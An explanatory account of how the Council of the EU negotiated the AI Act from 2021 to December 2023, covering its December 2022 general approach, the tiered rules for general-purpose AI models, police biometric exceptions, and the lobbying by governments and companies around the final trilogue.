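# The Council of the European Union in the negotiation of the EU AI Act

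## The Council and its common position of December 2022

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It bans a small number of AI practices, sets conditions for the sale and use of riskier systems and requires disclosure for some others. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021. The Council of the European Union, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, negotiated the final text with the European Parliament, and the two adopted it in 2024. The governments first had to agree among themselves, which took more than nineteen months. Ministers approved their common position on 6 December 2022, and it was the Council's starting point in talks with Parliament.

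### How the Council makes law

Each government sends to the Council the minister responsible for the subject under discussion. For the AI Act, these were the ministers for telecommunications and digital policy. The European Council is a different body, in which heads of state and government set the Union's broad direction but do not pass laws.

In the Council, national officials first go through a draft law article by article in a working party. For the AI Act, this was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society, or Telecom working party. The text then goes to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, which settles the Council's position before ministers vote. The member state holding the six-month rotating presidency chairs the meetings, writes the successive drafts (called compromise texts) and negotiates for the Council with Parliament.

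The presidency drafts the text and decides which comments to take up, but it cannot depart far from the other governments' positions because it needs their votes. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of the member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. No single government has a veto under this rule, though presidencies generally seek wider support than the minimum.

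The Council's common position is called a general approach. It is not yet law, because Parliament and the Council must both adopt the same text. Their negotiators meet with the Commission in closed sessions called trilogues to agree on that text. The general approach allowed the Council to enter trilogues once Parliament had adopted its own position, according to the Council's press release *Council of EU: General Approach on AI Act* (2022).

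Little of this happened in public. The Council's secretariat marked most drafts and national comments LIMITE, meaning restricted, and they became public through leaks or later releases. Campaign groups and law firms posted some of them, and the Council's online register now holds others. Some releases are incomplete, so the record of what each government wanted has gaps. In January 2022, for example, the secretariat released part of a table of comments from 17 governments, the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act - Consolidated table of comments* (2021), with the word "DELETED" marking the passages it removed.

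### The Commission's proposal and the presidency drafts

In October 2020, before the AI Act was proposed, the Council's German presidency issued conclusions on fundamental rights and AI, which called for action on the opacity, complexity and bias of some systems.

The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems into four tiers by risk. The Commission wanted to ban the practices it considered most harmful, such as social scoring by public authorities (rating people on their behaviour and treating them worse for a low score). High-risk systems could go on the market only if they met strict requirements. This tier covered AI in products that already needed an outside safety check, such as medical devices, and stand-alone uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Only transparency duties applied to limited-risk systems, and no duties applied to the rest. Most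 obligations fell on providers, the companies or bodies that develop a system and put it on the market. Users, who put the system to work, had fewer. National authorities would enforce the law, with fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher.

Four presidencies worked on this text. Coreper's note sending the final version to ministers, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the EU, 2022), sets out the sequence. Portugal held meetings and workshops between April and June 2021. Slovenia then wrote a partial draft covering Articles 1–7 (scope, definitions, bans and the classification of high-risk systems) and the first three annexes, which it presented on 30 November. In October, Slovenia had given governments two weeks to comment on 29 articles. Slovakia complained that the deadline left it no time to propose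 wording, and the Netherlands urged the Council to put thoroughness before speed.

France continued to work through the law in blocks of articles. It circulated Articles 8–15 in January 2022, and officials discussed Articles 40–52 on 22 February, according to Agence Europe's *French Presidency of EU Council wants to strengthen role*. By then, 21 governments had sent comments on the second half of the law, and the secretariat collected them in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act - Consolidated table of comments* (2022). The first full draft was ready on 17 June.

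On the same day, the incoming Czech presidency circulated the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). The paper named four unresolved issues (the definition of AI, high-risk classification, enforcement and national security) and gave governments numbered options for resolving each. Officials stated their preferences on 5 July. The presidency then wrote the options with the widest support into a second draft, as it explained in the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022). Further drafts followed in September and October. On 18 November, Coreper unanimously sent the final version to ministers, who approved it on 6 December.

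In its comments of autumn 2021, Czechia still doubted that the EU needed one law for all sectors and said nobody had shown that separate laws for each sector would fail. Denmark argued that common rules could create a genuine single market for trustworthy AI. Slovakia wanted the Council's lawyers to check whether the EU had the power to regulate some of the areas the law would cover. Ministers backed the single law at a half-day meeting that Slovenia devoted to the proposal, and Czechia did not reopen the question in its later options paper.

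### What counts as AI

The Commission had defined AI partly through a list of techniques in Annex I, which included statistical methods and search and optimisation as well as machine learning. Many governments thought this would cover ordinary software. The Netherlands warned that a broad definition, a long list of techniques and loosely worded high-risk areas could together put heavy duties on simple algorithms that threatened nobody's rights, and that small firms would be most affected.

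The Czech presidency's options for defining AI ranged from keeping the Commission's wording to covering only machine learning. In its general approach, the Council adopted a definition between these two. An AI system had to operate with "elements of autonomy" and infer how to achieve given objectives using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. Machine learning systems derive their behaviour from data, while logic- and knowledge-based systems reason over facts and rules, usually encoded by human experts. The Council said it wanted to distinguish AI clearly from more classical software.

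Deleting Annex I changed the definition of AI less than it appears, because the Council restored much of the annex's content in the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the head of the law). These included logistic regression, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation among the examples of machine learning. Wilson Sonsini called the new definition only "slightly narrower". Recital 6 set a firmer boundary by stating that a system running solely on rules written by people is not AI.

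Ireland saw a loophole in that sentence. Its October 2022 comments, in the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act - IE comments* (2022), gave the example of decision trees, algorithms that learn a branching set of rules from data. A company can train a tree, have an expert adjust the resulting rules and then deploy them as ordinary business rules. Ireland wrote that the word "solely" might exclude this in principle, but that companies could still get around the law. Germany had the opposite concern. In the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act - DE comments* (2022), it asked to remove expert systems, symbolic reasoning and search methods from the examples of logic-based AI, arguing that other laws already covered such processes. Both the sentence and the examples stayed.

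The governments also took some control from the Commission. The original proposal would have let the Commission update Annex I by delegated act, which it adopts itself and which Parliament or the Council can only block afterwards. The general approach replaced this with implementing acts, detailed rules that the Commission adopts under the control of a committee of member states.

### Which systems are high-risk

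The Council removed three uses from Annex III: the detection of deep fakes by police, crime analytics and the checking of travel documents. It added safety components of critical digital infrastructure, because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale. It also added risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, because badly designed systems could exclude people from cover. An earlier draft had dropped insurance, but the Czech presidency restored it in October in the Council of the EU's *Fourth Presidency compromise text* (2022). The final version exempted micro and small firms that build these insurance systems for their own use.

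The Commission had wanted the power to add uses to the list. The Council also let it delete a use if that use no longer posed significant risks and deleting it would not lower the overall level of protection.

The Council made a more far-reaching change by adding a filter in Article 6(3). Some governments feared that the broad terms of Annex III would cover harmless systems. Under the filter, a system listed in Annex III was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the relevant action or decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

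If a university buys a program to rank applicants, the program starts out as high-risk because Annex III lists systems that determine admission to education. Whether it stays high-risk depends on the part the ranking plays in the decision. If an admissions officer relies on the ranking, the output is not purely accessory and the program stays high-risk, even though a person signs the letter. The Council also wrote in the recitals that profiling of individuals would not normally count as accessory. A tool that translates foreign certificates so that staff can understand their general content would escape the high-risk requirements, because the Council named translation for information, along with document management, as an example of an output with minor relevance.

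Estonia opposed this test in October 2022, in comments that the secretariat circulated as the Council of the EU's *Member State comments on first part of third compromise proposal on AIA*. It agreed that Annex III needed limits. It thought the entry on admissions plainly did not cover a tool that corrects the grammar of an acceptance letter, but that saying so might help. However, it argued that systems that only advise a human decision-maker were behind some of the worst cases for fundamental rights so far, and that "purely accessory" was too vague to ensure they stayed covered. Whether an output is accessory depends on how the buyer uses it, which the provider often cannot know while building the system. Providers might also avoid their duties by writing into their contracts that customers may use the output only as an accessory, regardless of what customers did in practice.

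Estonia preferred an explicit list of exempt uses or, failing that, narrower wording. The general approach did not include the list, but it adopted the "high-risk unless" form Estonia had suggested, which makes high-risk status the default. It also matches Estonia's text for the follow-up rules almost word for word. Under those rules, the Commission would adopt implementing acts within a year of the law's entry into force, specifying when an output is purely accessory. This would reduce the vagueness, but a provider would still be unable to see what happens inside the admissions office.

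### Requirements and responsibilities

The Council kept the Commission's main requirements for high-risk systems but softened many of them to make them "more technically feasible and less burdensome". The French presidency had made many of these changes in January 2022. Training data had to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible" because, as the presidency noted in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text - Articles 8-15 and Annex IV* (2022), data sets can never be completely error-free. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) could submit simpler technical documentation if it served the same purpose. The presidency also acknowledged that requirements can conflict, for example when improving privacy reduces fairness, and let providers balance them.

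The Commission's proposal required providers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as those of intended use. France deleted this paragraph, explaining that another one now covered the risks of intended use. The other paragraph did cover those risks but did not mention misuse, and the general approach no longer required providers to consider misuse in the risk assessment. The article on human oversight still mentioned it.

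Several companies are often involved in supplying an AI product, so the Council also specified their responsibilities. A new Article 23a set out when another company in the chain must take on the provider's obligations, and other provisions covered cooperation between providers and users. The Council gave general-purpose AI, which other companies build into their own products, a separate title and left the details to a later implementing act.

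### Bans, scope and transparency

The Council extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, reasoning that their scores can also lead to discrimination and exclusion. It also widened the ban on systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The Commission's text protected people who were vulnerable because of age or disability, and the Council added people in a difficult social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty.

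The general approach also narrowed the law's scope. It excluded AI research and development to respect freedom of science, although a product of that research would fall under the law once it reached the market. People using AI for purely personal purposes would have only transparency duties. The Council excluded military and national-security uses and gave the police more freedom to use AI.

The Council's transparency rules would require anyone using an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it, unless the law permits the system's use in criminal investigations. The Commission had already proposed this duty in a sentence that also covered another type of system, and the Council gave it a separate paragraph. Many public bodies that use high-risk systems would also have to register that use in an EU database.

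The Netherlands had asked in 2021 whether the proposal gave people affected by AI sufficient legal protection. The Council's modest answer was that anyone who suspected a breach could complain to the national authority and expect it to handle the complaint under its normal procedures.

### Testing, supervision and fines

To make the law friendlier to innovation, the Council expanded the provisions on regulatory sandboxes, where companies develop and test new systems under an authority's supervision. A company that followed the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith would face no fines, though it would still be liable for damage.

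Providers could also test Annex III systems on real people outside a sandbox. They would send a test plan to the national authority and could go ahead if it did not object within 30 days. Tests could last up to 12 months. Participants generally had to give informed consent, and it had to be possible to reverse or disregard the system's outputs.

Some governments doubted that every national authority had the staff and expertise to enforce such a law. The options paper suggested shared testing facilities and experts, a stronger European Artificial Intelligence Board, or direct enforcement by the Commission in exceptional cases. The Council chose the shared resources and the stronger Board and left enforcement with the member states. The Board would have one representative from each government, one of whom would chair it, and the Commission would attend without a vote.

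The Council kept the Commission's highest fine but reserved it for banned practices. For SMEs, it replaced the large fixed sums with a share of turnover.

| Breach | Maximum fine for larger companies (whichever is higher) | Maximum fine for SMEs |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover | 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Most other obligations | €20 million or 4% | 2% |
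| Incorrect or misleading information to authorities | €10 million or 2% | 1% |

Under the Commission's proposal, a small firm with a turnover of €10 million could have been fined up to €30 million for using a banned system. The Council's common position would cap that fine at €300,000. It would also give companies more time to prepare, as most of the law would apply three years after entry into force instead of two.

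### Reactions

Wilson Sonsini judged the common position broadly more business-friendly than the Commission's draft. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, said that the Council had improved crucial points but that too much attention to risk could still slow down AI development in Europe. The Council kept risk at the centre for the sake of proportionality, so that the rules would be only as strict as the danger a system poses. Ivan Bartoš, the Czech deputy prime minister for digitalisation, called the outcome "a delicate balance" between innovation and fundamental rights.

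The vote in Coreper was unanimous, but Germany did not regard the agreed text as final, according to Table.Media's *AI Act still about details* (2022). In the Council of the EU's *General approach - Statement by Germany* (2022), the German government supported the general approach, referred to the written comments it had sent on 8 November, and asked for them to receive "serious and careful consideration" in the negotiations with Parliament.

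## Rules for general-purpose AI, 2021 to December 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal classified an AI system by its intended purpose, the use its provider had in mind. This works badly for a system without a single purpose. The same language model can translate letters, answer customers and rank job applicants (a high-risk use), often inside products that other companies sell. Lawmakers had to decide how to divide responsibility between the model's developer and the companies that build on it. In 2021 a Council draft exempted the developers. By December 2023 the Council had accepted legal duties for them, with stricter ones for the most powerful models.

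### From exemption to deferred duties

Slovenia's draft of November 2021 added an Article 52a, under which general-purpose systems had no "intended purpose" as the Act used the term. The Council's cover note explained that selling or using such a system would therefore not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Duties would arise only when someone combined the system with a high-risk application, according to *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), a summary by the digital policy group Open Future. A firm that built recruitment software on a language model would thus have been responsible for a model that it had not built and might not be able to inspect.

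France reversed this in May 2022. Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022) reports that France deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c, citing the need to share responsibility fairly along the supply chain. National officials discussed the text on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. The full French draft of June, the Council of the European Union's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to any general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. Its developer would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity, but would not have to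 meet the requirements on record-keeping and human oversight.

The Czech presidency kept the French articles but postponed most of the duties until a further decision. Article 4b of the general approach covered a language model that a software firm could build into a recruitment tool, even if no firm had done so, but the model's developer did not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. The Commission would first adopt an implementing act adapting those requirements to general-purpose systems, within 18 months of the law's entry into force and after a consultation and an impact assessment. It could not adopt the act if a qualified majority in a committee of member states voted against the draft. The developer would have to comply only once the act applied, and would then check its own compliance without an outside assessor. Even without the act, developers had to give companies building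 high-risk systems the information they needed.

A developer could also avoid Article 4b by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. It had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the developer had sufficient reason to think customers might misuse the system.

In its note to ministers, the Council of the EU explained that an implementing act would let member states "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. Parliament has no vote on such acts. The Council added that the Commission could take account of technical feasibility and market changes. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying, argued that the Council had postponed the difficult questions after an intense push by large technology companies.

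### Parliament's response to ChatGPT

Coreper had settled the Council's text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Parliament was still working on its position, so it could respond to the release. In March 2023 its lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky at all.

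Parliament dropped that idea and in June 2023 adopted a new Article 28b on foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary, developers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and account for them to the authorities. Developers of models that generate content would also have to disclose that the content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

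Parliament thus regulated the model itself, even before anyone built it into a product and whether or not it could be used for a high-risk purpose. It also wrote the duties into the law, whereas the Council had left most of them for the Commission and the committee of member states to set.

### The trilogues and the Council's mandates

Sweden held the presidency when Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, and the first trilogue followed immediately. The three institutions set out their priorities and asked their officials to work through the whole proposal. Spain took over in July. Its secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, Carme Artigas, became the Council's chief negotiator.

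On 18 July the negotiators agreed on some of the less controversial parts, including most of the chapter on support for innovation. They met again in Strasbourg on 2 and 3 October but could not agree on which systems should count as high-risk. The fourth trilogue, in Brussels on 24 October, included a political discussion of foundation models. The presidency planned the fifth for 6 December.

Artigas could make concessions only within the mandate set by the member states. Coreper revised the mandate on high-risk rules on 29 September, and the presidency asked for further changes on 17 October. At that stage it sought only early reactions to its ideas on foundation models and offered no legal wording. For the last trilogue, it sent Coreper requests on twelve topics, in several parts, for meetings on 29 November and 1 December. According to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU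 Council fine-tunes its compromise*, the ambassadors were due to discuss foundation models at the second meeting, and France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach.

### Spain's tiered plan

In an October note, the presidency of the Council of the EU proposed keeping the Council's rules for general-purpose systems and adding duties for the models underneath them. It argued that companies building on a model needed information from its developer to make safe products, and that the most capable models might pose "systemic" risks that nobody yet fully understood, such as danger to life on a large scale or mass disinformation. The plan had three tiers, and its user numbers were provisional.

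| Tier | Which models or systems | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks | Document the model and its training; evaluate it with standard tests; inform companies that build on it and let them test it |
| Very capable foundation models | Models trained with as much computation as the best models expected in 2024–25 | The duties above, plus testing by outside experts, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular independent audits |
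| General-purpose systems used at scale | Systems with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Testing by outside experts and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

The outside experts would carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave to find its weaknesses. A new AI Office inside the Commission would vet the experts and receive their results. It would also enforce the rules for foundation models and widely used systems, and could suspend a model as a last resort. National authorities would continue to supervise other AI systems.

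The presidency measured computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. It acknowledged that computation was only a proxy for a model's capabilities, because nobody had reliable tools to predict or measure them. A model above the threshold would count as very capable unless its developer showed otherwise. The AI Office could also place a model below the threshold in the stricter tier, for example after a warning from scientists.

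On the day of the fourth trilogue, the industry association European AI Forum, the German start-up Aleph Alpha and two other companies issued a statement opposing the threshold, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). It argued that the amount of computation had no bearing on a model's risk, that the threshold would need constant updating and that companies could easily get around it. The signatories did not oppose tiers as such. They wanted lighter rules for developers that published their models and documentation, and accepted outside testing and independent audits for those that did not.

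On 7 November the presidency explained how the rules would be enforced. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the Commission alone would investigate certain breaches, on its own initiative or after a complaint, and could demand access to a model.

### The French, German and Italian paper

Germany, France and Italy, the three largest member states, had already distanced themselves from this approach when they circulated a joint paper on 18 November, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), was a non-paper, which governments use to put forward ideas informally. In it, the three governments welcomed Spain's search for a compromise but rejected a two-tier system for foundation models.

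The three governments argued that the Act should regulate the uses of AI and not the technology itself, because the risks came from how it was used. They accepted rules for general-purpose systems but opposed "un-tested norms" for the models underlying them. They wrote that unnecessary burdens would hinder innovation in Europe, and they wanted European companies to emerge as global competitors in AI.

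France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding rules for models. Developers would have to produce a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and its limits. Following industry practice, the card might include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the intended uses, and the results of bias studies and security tests. A governance body could write guidelines and check how developers applied them. There would be no sanctions at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and did not correct the breaches, the EU could introduce penalties after an observation period and an impact assessment.

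On 28 November a group of AI experts wrote to the German government warning of "a weakened or failed AI Act" if the law did not cover foundation models. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, quoted the letter a week later and argued that the plan amounted to lofty principles without outside checks or penalties. This was somewhat unfair, since the plan allowed for checks by a public body and for later penalties. But the checks were optional, and no developer would face a penalty until the EU had set up a new system for imposing one.

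The argument for regulating uses also did not address part of Spain's case. A recruitment firm can test how a model ranks applicants, but it cannot easily find out whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid. Model cards would give the firm more information but would not oblige the developer to reduce that risk.

### Lobbying of the member states

Large American companies lobbied governments directly during the trilogues. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained their position papers from the Swedish government and published them. In September 2023 Google told member states that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only when deployed for high-risk uses. Microsoft preferred Parliament's approach to the Council's, which it thought would classify too many systems as high-risk, but wanted to delete the references to independent experts. Meta sent a 134-page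 table of the three institutions' texts alongside its own suggested wording.

Two European start-ups had higher-level access. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, also attended a cabinet retreat in August. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the German government's position.

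French President Emmanuel Macron invited two start-ups to dinner, Dust and Mistral AI, which had been founded that spring. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that the highest level of the state had announced a measure based on something he had said the week before. Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs. He had called for more regulation while in office, but in 2023 he helped initiate an open letter in which 150 companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

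Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two start-ups "tipped the scales". The meetings and papers show that the start-ups had access and made arguments the governments later used, but not that the governments would otherwise have taken a different view. The German economy ministry was already looking for ways to raise its profile in AI in April 2023, and the Commission's original proposal, which predated both campaigns, was already based on regulating uses. The three governments also went further than the statement Aleph Alpha had signed in October, which accepted tiers and outside testing. The case for influence is stronger in France, because its own presidency had proposed direct duties for general-purpose systems in 2022.

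In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in the company. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft's lobbying.

### The settlement of 6–7 December

After the three governments' intervention, the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules, according to *AI Act at risk* (2023), a commentary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The presidency put a similar compromise to ambassadors in a Council note of 28 November. It now used the term "general-purpose AI models" and described the obligations as "very limited".

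The new text dropped compulsory testing by outside experts, regular independent audits and the separate tier for widely used systems. A model would instead count as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOPs or it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Developers could show compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission, and a footnote suggested mentioning model cards. The presidency had moved towards the three governments but had not accepted self-regulation. The duties remained binding, and the Commission could fine developers and order them to withdraw a model.

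The fifth trilogue began on 6 December and ran for about 22 hours. *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a leaked draft with that date in its file name, revised the Commission's bridging text. Some points were still in brackets, but the draft contained the main elements of the settlement.

All developers of general-purpose models would have to:

- keep technical documentation and provide it to the authorities on request;
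- give companies building on the model the information they need;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The first two duties came from Spain's October plan, which adopted Parliament's idea of regulating the model itself. Parliament had first demanded the training summary, and the draft extended it beyond copyrighted material. Parliament also wanted a broad duty to address risks for every model, but did not get it. Spain's November text had required all developers to evaluate their models, but the December draft limited this to models with systemic risk.

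Developers of those models would also have to test them against deliberate attempts to make them fail, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents and energy use. Most of these duties came from the presidency's texts. Energy reporting reflected Parliament's environmental demands. The presidency had asked governments in November whether they could accept a limited version. Testing by outside experts did not return as a general duty.

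The draft lowered the training-compute threshold for the stricter rules from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOPs. The number of business users no longer triggered those rules automatically, though the Commission could consider it when designating a model. The threshold itself came from Spain's October plan. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that only OpenAI's GPT-4 exceeded it.

The codes of practice were the three governments' clearest gain, although Spain had already proposed in October a voluntary code for the most capable models. The governments had wanted codes to replace legal duties, but in the draft a code was one way to meet those duties. If the developer of a systemic-risk model did not follow a code, it had to show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

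Open-source developers received an exemption if they published the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. They would still have to publish the training summary, and a bracketed passage in the draft left undecided whether they also needed a copyright policy. The exemption did not apply to models with systemic risk. The presidency had asked governments in November whether they could accept such an exemption, which suggests the exemption did not begin as a Council demand. The Council's 2022 definition had explicitly included open-source systems. The European AI Forum had asked in October for lighter rules for open models.

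Little of the Council's 2022 mechanism remained by December. The November text still provided for an implementing act to adapt the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, but the December draft did not. The presidency had also wanted member states to control changes to the computing threshold through implementing acts, but had warned them that it might have to give way to Parliament. Under the draft, the Commission could change the threshold by delegated act, without a vote in the committee of member states. The committee would still vote on approving codes of practice.

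The negotiators had largely settled the rules for general-purpose AI when they paused the talks on 7 December. The next day they returned to the prohibitions and the rules for police.

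## Rules for police, borders and national security, 2021 to December 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal banned police from using live remote biometric identification in public places, with three exceptions. Such systems recognise people at a distance, usually by comparing faces on camera with a list of wanted people. Police could still use them to search for victims of crime, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to look for suspects. The suspect's offence had to be one of the 32 types on the European arrest warrant list and carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. A court or an independent authority had to approve each use. The Council wanted wider exceptions and Parliament wanted none. The negotiators settled the dispute on 8 December 2023, the last day of talks.

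### The Council's position up to 2022

In the first half of 2022, the French presidency proposed looser rules for police. According to Statewatch's *Plans to loosen controls on law enforcement use of artificial intelligence*, the draft no longer required a threat to be imminent before police could use live identification, and it also let them use it to protect infrastructure. They could use it to look for suspects in any offence punishable by at least five years' detention. France also wanted to keep police and migration systems out of the public EU database of high-risk systems.

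The general approach of December 2022 retained much of this. For suspects, it kept the arrest warrant list and added other offences carrying at least five years in prison. It tightened the rule for urgent cases. The Commission would have let police apply for approval after using the system, but the Council required them to apply without undue delay and to stop at once if the authority refused. The Council told ministers that police needed an "appropriate level of flexibility" in using high-risk systems and that the law had to respect the confidentiality of their operational data.

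Police forces had lobbied for such changes. In May 2022 the European Police Chiefs Convention publicly called for exemptions, while the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior officers, worked out of public view. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document that credits the group's lobbying with "important changes in the Council position", including on remote biometrics and on publishing which systems police use. The claim comes from the lobbyists themselves, but the general approach did contain such exemptions.

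The Council also widened the Act's military exclusion. The Commission's proposal had excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. The general approach dropped the word "exclusively" and excluded systems used for "activities concerning military, defence or national security". The exclusion applied regardless of who carried out the activities, so it also covered private contractors.

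### Parliament's bans and the governments' response

In June 2023 Parliament removed every exception for live identification and extended the ban from police to all users. It also wanted to ban four other practices, at least in part:

- biometric categorisation, which sorts people by sensitive traits such as religion on the basis of their faces or other bodily data;
- emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education;
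- predictive policing, which estimates who will commit an offence;
- the untargeted collection of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases.

Police could search recorded footage for a person only with a judge's approval and in connection with a serious crime that had already taken place.

Spain's presidency answered in October with a package under which the Council would accept a few narrow bans, treat the other practices as high-risk and add safeguards for live identification. In its note to ambassadors, the Council of the EU called biometric categorisation and predictive policing important tools for law enforcement. It said national officials were open to only one of Parliament's new bans, the one on face scraping.

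Little of what individual governments said about this package is public. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), written for the investigative journalism group Investigate Europe, draws on an analysis of more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings and interviews with people who attended the negotiations. It quotes Spain's ambassador as telling the October meeting that predictive policing was "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement". The presidency's note uses almost the same words, which makes the quotation credible.

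On 15 November 2023, France warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the Act did not permit wider use of these technologies. Nine days later it wrote that police had to be able to search for violent extremists by signs of belief, such as a badge. At the Coreper meeting of 29 November:

- Denmark said that any ban had to be proportionate and should apply only where there was a risk of discrimination. The Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia took a similar line.
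- Ireland, Czechia and Finland opposed a complete ban on predictive policing.
- France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary wanted to allow live identification for more offences.
- Greece demanded that the bans exclude prisons and border zones.

These are short extracts from selected meetings, and some of the article's other claims come from anonymous sources. The extracts show what these governments asked for, but not how hard they pressed or whether others spoke against them. The presidency's note for the same meeting supports the general picture, because in it the Council of the EU referred to the member states' "very limited flexibilities" on the bans.

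On the day of that meeting, 15 civil society groups, including Amnesty International, sent the Council an open letter, *Council risks failing human rights in the AI Act* (EDRi, 2023). They called for a full ban on remote biometric identification in public places and argued that partial bans would probably legitimise surveillance rather than limit it.

### The text of the last trilogue

An official who took part in the talks told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators did not get to the prohibitions until 6am, when everyone was exhausted after a night of talks. The presidency then tabled a text headed "final deal". Henning published the text in full in *The Member States' Wish List* on netzpolitik.org, a German digital rights news site.

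Parliament's side was divided. According to press reports that Henning cites, Tudorache supported the Council's demands at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament, whose party governed Spain. Benifei, Parliament's other lead negotiator, opposed them, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on a counter-list with more bans.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Council text, December 2023 | Final Act |
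|---|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public places | Ban without exceptions | Ban for police, except to find certain victims, prevent threats to life or terrorism, or pursue 19 types of offence | Similar, but with missing persons added and 16 types of offence |
| Identification from recordings | Ban, unless a judge approves a search linked to a serious crime | No ban; high-risk rules and notification of the authorities | No ban; high-risk rules, and police need approval for targeted searches |
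| Biometric categorisation | Ban for sensitive traits, except for approved therapy | Ban for listed traits, unless they have a direct link with a specific crime or threat | Ban on inferring listed traits, with an exemption for sorting biometric data |
| Emotion recognition | Ban in policing, border control, workplaces and education | Ban in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons | Same as the Council text |
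| Predictive policing | Ban on predicting offences by profiling people or groups | Ban on investigating someone solely because of an AI prediction | Ban on predicting a person's offences solely from profiling or personality traits |
| Untargeted face scraping | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Border control | High-risk rules for more uses, including identifying people and forecasting migration | High-risk rules for identifying people, but not for document checks or forecasts | Same as the Council text |

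The Council did best on emotion recognition. Police and border authorities may use it under the high-risk rules, and negotiators kept the exemption from disclosing it in criminal investigations. Maggiore and colleagues report this correctly but wrongly add that shops may no longer track customers to analyse their buying intentions. The ban on emotion recognition covers only workplaces and education.

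The final rule on predictive policing falls between the two positions. Under the Council's text, police could have scored every resident of a district on how likely they were to offend, as long as they did not open an investigation based on the score alone. The Act bans such a score if it is based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective facts linked to a crime. Maggiore and colleagues write that the Act allows predictive policing as long as humans oversee it, but an officer's review would not by itself make a banned score legal. The ban does not cover predictions about places.

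The rule on biometric categorisation is harder to interpret. Henning wrote, based on early reports, that Parliament seemed to have won. Article 5 of the Act does omit the Council's exception for traits linked to a crime, but it exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police are free to use such systems on anyone. This probably goes too far, because Recital 30 gives the example of sorting images by hair or eye colour, which is very different from inferring a person's religion. The badge in France's example is not a bodily feature, so searching for it may not count as biometric categorisation.

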